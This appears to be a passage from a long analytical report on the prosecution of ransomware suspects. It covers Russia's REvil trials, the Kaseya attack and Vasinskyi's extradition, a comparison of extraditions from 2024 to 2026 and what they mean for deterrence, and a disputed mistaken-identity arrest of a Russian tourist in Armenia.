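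The case went to a military court in St Petersburg; one of the defendants, Artem Zayets, was a retired senior warrant officer. Disagreements among prosecutors delayed the hearings several times, and the court eventually split the case in two. *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering* (Paganini, 2024) dates the first verdict to 25 October 2024. According to GBHackers, Zayets received four and a half years, Alexei Malozemov five, Khansvyarov five and a half and Puzyrevsky six. All four had denied the charges.

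The other four, Andrei Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotaev, pleaded guilty. On 23 June 2025 the court sentenced each to five years and released them immediately, because it counted their time in detention towards the sentence. They had spent about three years and five months in custody, so each day must have counted for nearly a day and a half. If the court treated Zayets the same way, he had about half a year or less left to serve when it sentenced him.

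The court also confiscated two BMWs, 51.8 million roubles and $497,000 from Bessonov, and a Mercedes from Korotaev, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud*. The cash was about an eighth of the roubles and most of the dollars the FSB reported seizing in 2022.

### Why Russia made the arrests

The arrests have three plausible explanations. Russia may have begun to cooperate in earnest, it may have been bargaining with the United States before invading Ukraine, or it may have given up a few people it could easily spare. More than one could be true, because a government may cooperate to gain something to bargain with, and may arrest only people it can easily spare when it does.

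The main evidence for real cooperation comes from before the raids. Russia had been asking for regular talks on cybersecurity since 2020, and the treaty channel had been working for about four months, a reasonable time for investigators to turn foreign evidence into arrests. Russia also kept the men in prison long after it had anything to gain from Washington by holding them. If the arrests had been only a show, the government could have released the suspects in the spring of 2022 and blamed the Americans, as the defence lawyers suggested.

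Russian officials say they could not prosecute the ransomware attacks without more American evidence. Shakirov thought this might look like an excuse but was not surprising, because the victims were abroad and the police would need evidence from them or from foreign investigators. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* also attributes the lack of charges over attacks on foreign companies to the breakdown in cooperation.

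This explanation is incomplete. The FSB chose the payment card charge on 14 January, when the channel was open and Washington was praising it. Investigators may have meant to add ransomware charges later, and Lebedev's reference to "other crimes" suggests they did. But American material had been arriving since September, and the FSB had seized the suspects' computers. Either that evidence was too weak to prove any of the attacks, or nobody in Russia tried very hard to use it.

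Many observers suspect a bargain because of the timing. Alperovitch called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy" and read them as a Russian offer to keep cooperating if the United States refrained from severe sanctions over Ukraine. Some observers quoted in Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) thought Russia could have arrested the men months earlier.

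But the date alone is weak evidence. The raids came seven months after Geneva, near the start of the period Biden had set for judging the results, so a Kremlin with no plans for Ukraine might have acted at about the same time. No public document shows that Russia offered the arrests in exchange for anything. The arrests were still probably a signal to Washington. Russian police don't usually publicise their help to the FBI, but this time the FSB prominently announced the American request and the state news agency RIA Novosti published video of the raids.

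The choice of suspects suggests more clearly that the arrests were a token gesture. In spring 2026 German police named Daniil Shchukin, a 31-year-old Russian, as the head of both REvil and its predecessor GandCrab. He is thought to live in Krasnodar. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the police link him to at least 130 acts of sabotage and extortion in Germany between 2019 and 2021, and that a US court filing from February 2023 had already tied him to REvil's money. Photographs from the same year appear to show him at a birthday party in Krasnodar.

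The eight men who stood trial did not include Shchukin or Yevgeny Polyanin, a Russian whom US prosecutors had charged over REvil attacks two months before the raids. If the Germans are right that Shchukin led the group, the FSB either failed to identify him, despite its claim to have found every member, or knew who he was and left him alone. The FSB did not publish the name the Americans had given it, so it is impossible to tell which.

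Justin Sherman's DFRLab article on the FSB officer in Perm calls the REvil "shutdown" "wildly overhyped in Western media". Sherman argues that Russia's reason for arresting a hacker usually has much less to do with the crime itself than with whom he attacked and where he stands among other criminals. Recorded Future puts REvil among the cases with "lenient or performative outcomes" and refers to suspended sentences. This understates the punishment of the four men released in 2025, who had spent more than three years in custody, even if Russia lost little by arresting them.

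Sherman is right about the coverage, which treated the raids as the end of a major ransomware group. Most likely, the two governments did begin to cooperate, and Russia used the opportunity to give Washington a visible success while giving up little, at a time when Russia wanted something to bargain with. If Russia had wanted to punish REvil for its attacks, it is hard to explain why the charges were for card fraud and why Shchukin was not among the defendants. The long detention suggests that Russia wanted more than a day of good publicity, although a Russian criminal case can also continue because no official wants to be the one who closes it.

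### How quickly the haven opened and closed

The raids came seven months after the Geneva summit. Russia invaded Ukraine 41 days later, and by early April the United States and Russia had both acknowledged that their talks had stopped. A suspect who was safe in Moscow in the summer of 2021 could therefore be in jail by winter, without any change in Russian law, and other suspects could feel safe again by spring.

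Cooperation was slow to build because the United States and Russia had to restore contacts, send evidence and open a criminal case, but either could end it with a single decision. Washington withdrew in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and American prosecutors lost their best means of reaching suspects inside Russia. The withdrawal did not help the men already in custody, because a Russian court now controlled their case.

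Even when Russia was most cooperative, it offered only to try suspects at home. The United States could supply names and evidence, but Russian officials decided whom to arrest and what to charge them with. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how Russia would treat a hacker with powerful friends, such as Yakubets, whose group the talks also covered.

Khramov said in December 2025 that cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it, under the 1999 treaty, which is still in effect (Interfax, 2025). Meanwhile, Germany has put Shchukin on the EU Most Wanted list. Its police assume that he is in Russia but have not ruled out that he travels.

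## The Kaseya case: one suspect who travelled and one who did not

German police have good reason to care whether Shchukin travels. On 8 November 2021, two months before the raids in Russia, the US Justice Department announced charges against two other men over attacks using REvil ransomware. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian, was already in custody in Poland because he had crossed the border a month earlier. Yevgeny Polyanin, a 28-year-old Russian, was thought to be at home in Siberia. Vasinskyi is now serving a long sentence in the United States, while Polyanin has lost several million dollars but apparently remains free.

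### How the attack passed through Kaseya's software

Kaseya, a Miami company, sells VSA, a program for managing computers remotely. Many of its customers are managed service providers, firms that small businesses such as dentists and restaurants pay to look after their computers. A provider uses a VSA server to install updates on all its clients' machines, so anyone who takes over that server can install software on those machines too.

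On 2 July 2021 the attackers used previously unknown flaws in VSA to get past the login on servers that providers ran themselves, then sent ransomware to the providers' clients as if it were an ordinary update. Kaseya said in an incident report quoted by TechTarget that it had found no evidence that the attackers had altered its code.

Kaseya (2021) estimated that the attackers had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers and hit 800 to 1,500 businesses further down the supply chain, an average of 16 to 30 for each breached customer. The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021) reports that outside experts suspected the estimate was too low. CyberScoop's *US charges 2, seizes more than $6 million as part of dragnet* (2021) reports that the victims included schools in New Zealand, a large Swedish grocery chain and two towns in Maryland.

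Kaseya shut down access to the software within an hour of the first warning and contacted the FBI almost immediately. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, later said that this early help had allowed investigators to trace the attack to Vasinskyi.

### From a sealed indictment to a Texas prison sentence

US prosecutors obtained an indictment against Vasinskyi on 11 August 2021, less than six weeks after the attack. He had not hidden his identity well. Krebs on Security (2021) traced two nicknames in the indictment to forum accounts from 2013, and linked an email address used for those accounts to his profile on the Russian social network VKontakte. The profile listed the FBI's tip line as his telephone number and, as of 3 October, Lublin in eastern Poland as his current city. CyberScoop's *US seeks extradition of alleged Ukrainian scammer arrested at Polish border stop* describes a page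 with matching details and pictures of a young man walking through Paris. If the page was his, he was probably used to visiting the European Union.

On 8 October he crossed from Ukraine into Poland at Dorohusk, where Polish authorities arrested him on a provisional warrant requested by the United States. He denied the accusations. According to Rev's *DOJ Charges 2 Men in Ransomware Attacks Press Conference Transcript* (2021), a reporter later asked why he had travelled. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, would not say, but replied, "boy, are we glad he did". Nothing public suggests that American agents lured him across the border, although Wray's answer does not rule it out.

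Vasinskyi's extradition took less than five months, though a lawyer close to the case had told CyberScoop that it "could take forever". He arrived in Dallas on 3 March 2022 and appeared in court the following week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Ransomware Defendant Extradited to United States and Arraigned in Texas*; Sodinokibi is another name for REvil. Later that year he pleaded guilty to all 11 counts, AFP reported.

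On 1 May 2024 the court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison, out of a possible 115 years, and ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme* attributes more than 2,500 attacks to him. His prison sentence was more than twice as long as the longest that a Russian court gave the REvil defendants it tried for card fraud.

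Prosecutors said his attacks demanded about $767 million in ransoms and that victims paid $2.3 million, according to 6abc's *DOJ charges 2 men allegedly behind REvil ransomware attacks*. The restitution order is about seven times what victims paid. Ransoms are only part of the cost of an attack. Even a victim who refuses to pay has to repair its systems and may lose business in the meantime.

Officials have described Vasinskyi's role inconsistently. Attorney General Merrick Garland said in 2021 that the indictment accused Vasinskyi and others of writing REvil, but the Justice Department called him an affiliate when it announced his sentence.

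### Why the indictment stayed secret

While an indictment is sealed, American officials may reveal its existence only as necessary to issue or carry out a warrant. This exception lets prosecutors ask a foreign government to arrest the suspect.

Garland did not say at the press conference why this indictment had been sealed, but prosecutors probably wanted it kept secret so that Vasinskyi would keep travelling, since Ukraine could not extradite him.

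Prosecutors handled the case of another Ukrainian, Mark Sokolovsky, similarly. He was already in custody in the Netherlands when they unsealed charges accusing him of helping to run a data-stealing program called Raccoon Infostealer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Newly Unsealed Indictment Charges Ukrainian National with International Cybercrime Operation*.

This reason does not explain why Vasinskyi's indictment stayed sealed for another month after his arrest. Investigators may have wanted to avoid warning other suspects. Police were questioning people and searching premises in several countries, and Romanian police arrested two more REvil suspects only a few days before the announcement. Those arrests succeeded even though CyberScoop had found Polish court documents and, on 2 November, reported that Vasinskyi had been arrested.

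Secrecy has drawbacks too. The government cannot easily offer a public reward for a man it has not named, or sanction him without revealing its interest. This may be why prosecutors unsealed Polyanin's indictment on the same day, although he was still free. They had seized his money five weeks earlier, so he probably knew they were after him. Once his name was public, the Treasury could sanction him. The State Department also offered up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of REvil affiliates.

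### Polyanin lost his money but not his freedom

Prosecutors accuse Polyanin of about 3,000 attacks, including attacks on local governments in Texas in August 2019, and say he extorted about $13 million. That is more than five times what Vasinskyi's victims reportedly paid.

On 1 October 2021 the US government seized $6,123,652.21 from an account at FTX, then a large cryptocurrency exchange. The account was in the name of "Evegnii Igorevich Polianin", a different spelling of his name, according to FX News Group's *US Govt seeks forfeiture of over $6M seized from FTX account*. OffshoreAlert's *USA v. $1M in Name of Evegnii Polianin* (2022) lists a second complaint, for about $1 million from an account at Binance, another exchange.

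The government could do this without arresting him because it used civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property rather than its owner. Prosecutors had to show that the money came from crime, but they did not need Polyanin in court. It also helped that he had left the money with a foreign company that would comply with an American warrant. The government obtained final forfeiture of the $6.1 million in 2023.

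In August 2021 the FBI also seized about $2.3 million in cryptocurrency that it linked to another REvil suspect, Aleksandr Sikerin, whose last known address was in St Petersburg, according to CNN's *FBI seized roughly $2.3 million in cryptocurrency tied to ransomware attacks*. Wray presented such seizures as a way to hurt criminals sheltering in Russia. They make crime less profitable, but a suspect who remains free can try to make the money back.

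According to the FBI's wanted notice, Polyanin is believed to be in Russia, possibly in Barnaul, a city in southern Siberia. OpenSanctions' *Yevgeniy Igorevich Polyanin*, a record compiled from US government lists, shows him as wanted and under sanctions and gives a street address in Barnaul. English-language sources do not appear to have reported an arrest. The main obstacle to arresting him therefore seems to be his location rather than uncertainty about his identity.

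Garland said he hoped that any government with a ransomware suspect on its territory would do everything it could to hand that person over for prosecution. Russia's constitution bars the extradition of citizens such as Polyanin, and there is no public sign that Russia has put him on trial itself.

### What crossing the border changed

Ukraine was helping the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* credits the Ukrainian police and prosecutors with a "rapid response" that made the interviews and searches possible. But if Vasinskyi had stayed in Ukraine, it could not have extradited him either, because he was its citizen.

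Ukraine's government could not have removed the ban on surrendering citizens to another state just by signing a new treaty. Under Article 9 of the constitution, in Right of Assembly's *Constitution of Ukraine (as of 7 February 2019)*, Ukraine can conclude a treaty that conflicts with the constitution only after amending the constitution. An analysis in the Legal Tools Database describes a court opinion that Article 25 does not prevent Ukraine from surrendering a citizen to an international court, because the ban covers only surrender to another state. That reasoning would not permit surrender to an American federal court, which belongs to another state.

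In Poland, Vasinskyi was a foreigner, so Ukraine's ban on extraditing its own citizens did not apply, and Poland had an extradition treaty with the United States. Crossing the border at Dorohusk changed which country could decide whether to surrender him, but not the evidence against him or Ukraine's willingness to help. Ukraine can extradite foreigners too, as it later did with Vardanyan, an Armenian.

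If Vasinskyi had stayed in Ukraine, prosecutors there could still have charged him, using evidence their own police had helped collect. Russian prosecutors have apparently not charged Polyanin.

The Polish border has remained risky for Ukrainian suspects. Siwicki (2025), in *Zatrzymano hakera poszukiwanego na podstawie czerwonej noty Interpolu*, reports that on 13 April 2025 guards at another crossing, Medyka, stopped a 41-year-old Ukrainian suspected of hacking. The United States had obtained an Interpol red notice for him, and he too was taken into custody.

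### How much two cases can prove

Poland extradited Vasinskyi when Ukraine could not, which proves that one country can legally extradite a suspect whom another cannot. The comparison with Polyanin suggests that the seriousness of the accusations did not decide who went to prison, since prosecutors say Polyanin carried out more attacks and made much more money.

It is harder to say how much of the difference came from travel, because the two men also had different nationalities and lived in countries with very different relations with the United States. Other REvil cases don't solve this problem, because nationality and location largely go together in them too. Police arrested suspects in Poland and Romania, while Sikerin and Shchukin are not known to be in Western custody. Nor is Anatoly Kravchuk, a second Russian whom German police named alongside Shchukin, according to Krebs on Security.

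The cases of Russians who travelled are more informative. Shortly before the announcement about Vasinskyi and Polyanin, the Russian Vladimir Dunaev arrived in the United States from South Korea to face charges over the Trickbot malware. Between June and early September 2026, the United States obtained the extradition of three Russians accused of separate cybercrimes, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). Russian citizenship does not protect a suspect everywhere. Polyanin would probably face a real risk of arrest in Poland or South Korea, though not in every country.

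These cases are not enough to estimate how likely a travelling suspect is to be caught. An estimate would also require the number of suspects under secret indictment who crossed borders without being arrested, which prosecutors have good reason not to publish. Arrests usually become public, while failed attempts may stay sealed for years, so the known cases probably make travel look more dangerous than it is. Even Polyanin may have left Russia since 2021. He could have taken holidays in countries that would not arrest him, or passed unnoticed through one that would.

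## Arrests of ransomware suspects abroad, 2024–2026

Since 2024 Israel, Italy, Spain, Ireland and Ukraine have handed ransomware suspects to the United States, as Poland had done with Vasinskyi. The table lists six of these men. Irish police arrested one of them, Oleksii Lytvynenko, in 2023, but he did not reach an American court until 2025.

| Suspect | Nationality | Role | Arrest | Surrender | Months between | Outcome |
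|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rostislav Panev | Russian and Israeli | Alleged LockBit developer | Israel, August 2024 | 13 March 2025 | 7 | Detained pending trial |
| Aleksei Volkov | Russian | Sold access to company networks | Rome, Italy | By November 2025 | Unclear | 81 months in prison |
| Artem Stryzhak | Ukrainian | Nefilim and Hive affiliate | Spain, June 2024 | 30 April 2025 | 10 | 70 months in prison |
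| Oleksii Lytvynenko | Ukrainian | Conti hacker and developer | Ireland, July 2023 | October 2025 | 27 | Four years in prison |
| Karen Vardanyan | Armenian | Carried out Ryuk attacks | Kyiv, Ukraine, April (probably 2025) | Later the same year | 8 at most | Pleaded guilty, July 2026 |
| Roman Khlynovskiy | Kazakh | Alleged member of the "8-Digits Team" | Italy | By 16 November 2026 | Unclear | Awaiting trial |

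The list leaves out Evgenii Ptitsyn, whom South Korea handed over, and the suspects from the 8Base group whom police arrested in Thailand. It also omits Silnikau, whom US prosecutors accuse of creating the Ransom Cartel ransomware. Spanish police arrested him in Estepona, according to OCCRP's *Ransomware Kingpin Extradited to U.S. Faces Decades in Prison*.

The three Russians who reached American courts in the summer of 2026 faced charges over other kinds of hacking.

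| Suspect | Accusation | Arrest | Surrender | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Obrezko | Hacking companies and government agencies | Thailand, 6 November 2025 | By 9 June 2026 | 7 |
| Searzhudin Aktulayev | Sending malware to freelance workers | Cyprus, May 2025 | 28 August 2026 | 15 |
| Sergei Filimonov | Taking over bank accounts | Georgia | By 4 September 2026 | Unclear |

Obrezko worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017 and later for a Russian technology company. That company stole emails from Western governments on behalf of the Russian state, according to an FBI affidavit described in RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*. Obrezko has pleaded not guilty. Filimonov, a web developer, allegedly bought search advertisements that led bank customers to fake login pages. *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US* (Warminsky, 2026) puts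 the confirmed losses at about $14.6 million.

### Aleksei Volkov, who sold access

Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, was an initial access broker. He found weaknesses in company networks, broke in, and sold the access to criminals who installed ransomware. His customers included the Yanluowang group. He also received a share of the ransom when a victim paid.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* says a Russian hacker enabled dozens of attacks in the United States. The attacks cost victims more than $9 million, and the intended losses exceeded $24 million. Police in Rome arrested him after prosecutors in Indiana and Pennsylvania each obtained an indictment. The announcement does not give the date of the arrest or explain what he was doing in Italy.

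After Volkov's extradition, the two cases were combined in Indiana. On 25 November 2025 he pleaded guilty to six counts, including trafficking in access information, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. The court sentenced him on 23 March 2026 to 81 months, about half of Vasinskyi's sentence. He also agreed to repay at least $9,167,198.19, enough to cover the known victims' actual losses.

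Volkov's arrest probably caused some trouble for several groups at once, since he supplied more than one, but they could look for another broker.

### Rostislav Panev, who allegedly wrote code for LockBit

LockBit was at times the most active ransomware group in the world. It attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and collected at least $500 million in ransoms. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized control of the group's servers. In May the United States named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as LockBit's leader. Israeli police arrested Panev, then 51, that August after the United States requested his provisional arrest.

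According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*, investigators found an administrator's login details on Panev's computer. These gave access to a hidden online repository containing the source code for StealBit, a tool for copying victims' files, and for several versions of LockBit's "builder". Affiliates used the builder to make a custom copy of the ransomware for each victim. Police had seized LockBit's servers six months earlier, so Panev had had time to delete the login details.

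Investigators also traced payments of about $10,000 a month from LockBit's main administrator to Panev between June 2022 and February 2024. The payments totaled more than $230,000 and look like a salary. Khoroshev, by contrast, took a fifth of every ransom and made at least $100 million, according to New Lines' *The Story Behind a Russian Hacker's Arrest in the US*.

Panev admitted to Israeli authorities that he had done regular paid work for the group. He had written code to disable antivirus software, spread malware across a victim's network, and print the ransom note on every printer the network could reach. Israel extradited him on 13 March 2025, and a judge in New Jersey ordered him detained pending trial. American prosecutors do not appear to have announced a verdict since.

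Israel extradited Panev even though he was an Israeli citizen, whereas Russia and Ukraine cannot extradite their own citizens. His Russian citizenship did not help him either. The arrest also gave prosecutors the contents of his computer and his own account of his work, which they could hardly have obtained by charging him in his absence.

### Tourists, emigrants and refugees

Of these men, Obrezko best fits the description of a hacker caught on holiday, though RFE/RL found it unclear what he was doing in Thailand. He landed in Phuket at the end of October 2025, and Thai police arrested him at his hotel a week later. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hacking Suspect Wanted by the FBI Arrested on Thai Resort Island* reports that they were acting on an FBI tip that he was travelling to Thailand. Volkov may also have been a visitor, since prosecutors describe him as a resident of St Petersburg.

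Stryzhak was living in Barcelona when Spanish police arrested him. Lytvynenko had fled the war in Ukraine with his wife and child. Ireland gave the family temporary protection in 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *Ukrainian Man Extradited From Ireland to US Over Conti Ransomware Charges*, and he settled in Cork. Ukraine could not have extradited either man if he had stayed there. Suspects who emigrate lose that protection for longer than those who go abroad on holiday.

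Emigrants are probably also easier to arrest. They have an address and often a family, so American prosecutors have time to prepare the full extradition request. If the suspect is a tourist about to fly home, prosecutors have to rely on a provisional arrest and then file the full request by the treaty's deadline.

Vardanyan, an Armenian, was also abroad, in Ukraine. He took part in Ryuk ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, including one on a Michigan company that paid 200 bitcoin, then worth over $1.1 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Armenian National Extradited to the United States Pleads Guilty to Ransomware Extortion* says he has agreed to repay about the same amount.

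Ruslan Astamirov, a young LockBit affiliate from Chechnya, tried to emigrate to the United States. He told New Lines that in the spring of 2023 he and three cousins told their families they were going on holiday to Thailand. They instead flew through Dubai and Barcelona to Mexico and asked for asylum at the border crossing in Nogales, Arizona. Astamirov had about $350,000 to start a new life in Los Angeles, but the FBI already knew about him, and no extradition was necessary because he had come to the United States voluntarily.

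### How long surrender takes

The arrest and extradition dates are known, at least to within a few days, for five of the nine men in the two tables. These five waited 7, 7, 10, 15 and 27 months, a median of 10. Vasinskyi was extradited from Poland faster than any of them, in just under five months.

Vardanyan's extradition may have been quicker than some. The Record's *Alleged Ryuk ransomware gang member arrested in Ukraine and extradited to US* describes a 33-year-old foreigner whom Ukraine arrested in Kyiv in April and extradited to the US later that year. Ukraine did not name him, but his age and the accusations fit Vardanyan, who was 34 when he pleaded guilty in July 2026.

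American paperwork cannot explain much of the variation, because the formal request is due within three months at most. Nearly all of a long delay must come from the courts and ministers of the country holding the suspect. In Lytvynenko's case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Ireland in Connection with Conti Ransomware* reports that an Irish court detained him until the extradition proceedings ended in October 2025, but does not describe his arguments. A suspect who appeals at every stage can usually delay extradition much longer than one who consents, and courts also differ in how quickly they hear appeals.

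The seriousness of the case seems to have less effect on how long extradition takes. Panev, whom prosecutors accuse of building the tools of the world's most destructive ransomware group, was extradited from Israel after seven months. Lytvynenko waited almost four times as long and then received the shortest prison sentence in the first table.

In Italy, a court can interrupt an extradition even after the justice minister has approved it. On 19 October 2026 Zazoom's *Il Tar del Lazio annulla il sì di Nordio* (2026) reported that an administrative court had annulled the minister's approval for extraditing a Kazakh whom the United States accused of cyberattacks on several hospitals. Four weeks later Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh accused of extorting hospitals, appeared in a federal court in Tennessee. The Italian report did not name its suspect, so the two may be different people. If they are the same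 man, the Italian government must have overcome the ruling very quickly, perhaps by winning an appeal or issuing a new approval.

A suspect who expects to be convicted anyway may lose little by fighting extradition. Lytvynenko had spent about 38 months in custody when the American court sentenced him to 48 months. If his time in Ireland counts towards the sentence, he had less than a year left to serve.

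### How many suspects remain out of reach

LockBit offers the clearest comparison between suspects charged and suspects caught. By March 2025 prosecutors in New Jersey had charged seven alleged members. Three were in American custody: Panev and two affiliates who had pleaded guilty, Astamirov and Mikhail Vasiliev. The other four, Khoroshev, Matveev, Artur Sungatov and Ivan Kondratyev, were all Russians under US sanctions.

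None of those four was in American custody. New Lines reports that Matveev received 18 months of restricted liberty in Russia in December 2024, although no court seems to have announced it.

Three out of seven is a respectable result only because the New Jersey prosecutors charged so few people. The National Crime Agency estimated that LockBit had almost 200 affiliates. The prosecutors had charged five of them, and the two in custody were about 1% of all affiliates.

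Across all groups, arrests look even rarer. The first table lists two Russian citizens, Volkov and Panev. The United States has charged and sanctioned six Russians whom it does not hold, counting Yakubets, Polyanin and the four LockBit suspects. Six is a minimum because it covers only the best-known cases. It leaves out suspects whom only Germany has publicly named, such as Shchukin, and anyone under a sealed indictment.

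A more complete count could overstate the number of hackers, because the United States and its allies also sanction people who are not hackers, such as Yakubets's father-in-law, and several lists may include the same person. The LockBit figures cover only one American court district, so they would not include an affiliate whom another country tried itself.

Some suspects who remain free are not known to be in Russia. American authorities are still looking for Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, Stryzhak's alleged partner, and have offered $11 million for information about him, according to *Prolific Hive and Nefilim ransomware affiliate sentenced to 70 months in prison* (Kapko, 2026).

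### Whether the arrests deter anyone

American officials present these extraditions as a warning. After Spain extradited Stryzhak, the US attorney in Brooklyn said that ransomware criminals often work abroad "in the belief that American justice cannot reach them", and that Stryzhak's case proved them wrong (U.S. Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Extradited from Spain to Face Conspiracy to Use Ransomware Charge*).

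Officials also say they are bringing back more fugitives. When Khlynovskiy arrived, FBI Director Kash Patel counted 157 extraditions and said the number was up 121%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of "8-Digits Team" Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026). That increase implies an earlier figure of about 71. However, Patel was describing the FBI's pursuit of fugitives in general and did not say how many of the 157 were hackers.

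Convictions are also a poor measure. The Justice Department section that prosecutes most of these cases reports more than 220 convictions since 2020 (Otto, 2026, *Alleged ransomware group member extradited from Italy to face US charges*). That total includes intellectual property crime as well as hacking and does not separate suspects arrested abroad from those arrested in the United States.

RFE/RL, however, reported in a July 2026 article on Obrezko that countries around the world regularly arrested Russian hackers on American warrants until 2021, but have done so less often in the past five years. The article gives no annual figures. Patel and RFE/RL could both be right, because Patel was counting fugitives of all kinds, not just Russian hackers.

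Cyprus and Georgia handed over two more Russians within two months of that article. Aktulayev had been in custody since May 2025, so this does not show that police had begun to catch more of them. Some suspects wait seven months to be handed over and others more than two years, so several can arrive in one summer by chance.

The drop in arrests abroad that RFE/RL observed may be a sign that Russian hackers have been deterred from travelling. There is some direct evidence for this. Matveev advised other hackers not to leave Russia, and members of Evil Corp restricted their movements after the American sanctions. But the war has also made it harder for Russians to travel to the West. Astamirov said his group did not consider applying for American visas in 2023, because they were impossible to get. Fewer arrests could also mean that fewer countries are willing to help Washington, or that investigators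 have identified fewer suspects.

A hacker who avoids foreign travel can still attack companies from home. Evidence that arrests reduce the number of attacks is much harder to find, and several of these cases suggest that they don't. Lytvynenko was living in a country that could extradite him when Poland's surrender of Vasinskyi was recent news. Prosecutors say he still continued to commit cybercrime until days before his own arrest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026) says this included active ransomware operations after Conti had ended.

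Stryzhak knew the police might identify him. In 2021, shortly after he joined Nefilim, he asked a partner whether he should use a new username in case "the feds" hacked the group's website. The risk seems to have made him consider better precautions, but he did not stop.

Astamirov also knew that he might be arrested. He considered himself a minor figure and expected a short sentence because he assumed that American law resembled Russian law, but he faced up to 25 years. A long sentence cannot deter someone who doesn't know about it, so publicizing sentences may deter more people than adding a year or two to them.

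The risk of arrest abroad can last much longer than a hacker expects. The Moscow Times reports that prosecutors accuse Aktulayev of using about 255 fake accounts to send malicious files to some 80,000 people in 2016 and 2017. Cyprus arrested him about eight years later. This lasting risk may deter a hacker who hopes to retire abroad on his earnings more than the small chance of arrest in any one year does, but it is a weaker threat to someone content to stay in Russia.

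Refugees and emigrants can lose far more by staying home than a tourist loses by missing a holiday. Lytvynenko was escaping a war, and Astamirov wanted to leave a village where he saw no future. Only a very strong threat of arrest would outweigh such reasons, so their journeys are weak evidence of how an ordinary Russian affiliate decides whether to holiday abroad.

### The careful ones do not appear

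All of this evidence comes from people who were careless or unlucky. Investigators can arrest a hacker abroad only if they learn his name and he then enters a country that will hold him. A careful suspect can hide his identity and stay out of those countries.

Astamirov was easy to identify because he used one email address to open accounts under versions of his own name, and investigators connected the same address to LockBit. Obrezko reused a username and his Russian telephone number. Alexander Leslie, an adviser at Recorded Future, told RFE/RL that the FBI had identified Obrezko through a series of small mistakes rather than one catastrophic one.

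Obrezko may also have misjudged the danger of travelling. The Dutch government and Microsoft exposed his alleged hacking group in May 2025, five months before he flew to Thailand, but did not name its members. Bart van den Berg, who handled the Dutch response to one of the group's attacks, suggested that Obrezko had underestimated Western intelligence or overestimated Russia's protection.

After reading how investigators had caught Astamirov, Khoroshev wrote on a Russian crime forum that mistakes like Astamirov's made him feel very secure, and that more than 70% of LockBit's affiliates were careless about security. He had a motive to flatter himself, and the United States has since identified him too, though he is not known to have been arrested. Jon DiMaggio, a security researcher quoted in New Lines, similarly says that many ransomware hackers believe they will never be caught and take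 risks, including travel. He also says that LockBit's most experienced criminals moved to other groups after police seized its servers.

The men in the two tables are therefore unrepresentative of the hackers who are still free. If the most careful suspects stay at home or hide their names, police will keep arresting careless ones, and the cases will make hackers in general look more reckless than they are. The cases could also understate deterrence, because arrests may have persuaded some people to give up ransomware, and a hacker who quietly stops leaves no court record.

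## When an arrest abroad does not hold: mistaken identity and prisoner exchanges

A suspect arrested abroad may still never stand trial in the United States. The police may have the wrong man, or a local court may let him go. Russia can also make its own extradition request, or get him back later in a prisoner exchange.

Armenian authorities detained Aleksandr Yuryevich Ermakov, a Russian tourist, at Yerevan airport on 28 June 2026 at the request of the United States. His lawyers say he is not the man of that name whom the United States wants over REvil ransomware attacks. The attacks hit more than 1,000 organisations, including schools and hospitals, between April 2019 and July 2021.

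### Two men named Aleksandr Ermakov

According to SC Media's *Lawyers say Russian tourist detained in Armenia over mistaken identity* (2026), the defence believes the Americans are really looking for Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov, whom Australia, Britain and the United States sanctioned over the theft of customer data from the health insurer Medibank. He was the first cybercriminal Australia had ever sanctioned (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024).

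The two men have the same first name and surname but different patronymics, the middle names that Russians take from their father's first name. One man's father is named Yury and the other's is named Gennady. Russian documents routinely include the patronymic, while American ones often leave it out. The lawyers say that neither the US charges nor the Interpol notice included one, and suggest that an automated system matched the names and nobody checked the result.

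Most of what is known about the detained man comes from his family, through Russian media. His brother told the state news agency RIA Novosti that Ermakov comes from Omsk, lives in Moscow and had been on holiday in Armenia with his wife. He also said Ermakov used to work for the prison service, speaks no English and has no training in computing. His wife told Russia's Channel Five that he had trained as a lawyer. All of this may be true, but a guilty man's relatives might say much the same, and people can learn to hack without a degree.

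The brother also said that the arrest warrant contained Ermakov's passport details and, according to Life.ru, that the Americans had issued it only a day before the flight. If he is right, somebody had connected this passport with the American case before Ermakov reached the check-in desk, which makes the arrest harder to explain as a simple mix-up at the airport. Investigators may have had evidence against him, or somebody looking for the other Ermakov may have found this one's travel booking and copied the passport number from it.

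According to PanARMENIAN.Net, an Armenian law enforcement source said that the detainee's personal data fully matched the international notice. This does not rule out mistaken identity, because the data would also match if the notice had been filled in with the wrong man's passport details.

Photographs would be more useful. The Australian government published several of the man it sanctioned, so officials could easily compare them with the detained man. If the two men look nothing alike, the United States has either made a mistake or wants the detained Ermakov for separate reasons. American prosecutors do not appear to have said publicly which man they mean.

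### Seventy-two hours, then forty days

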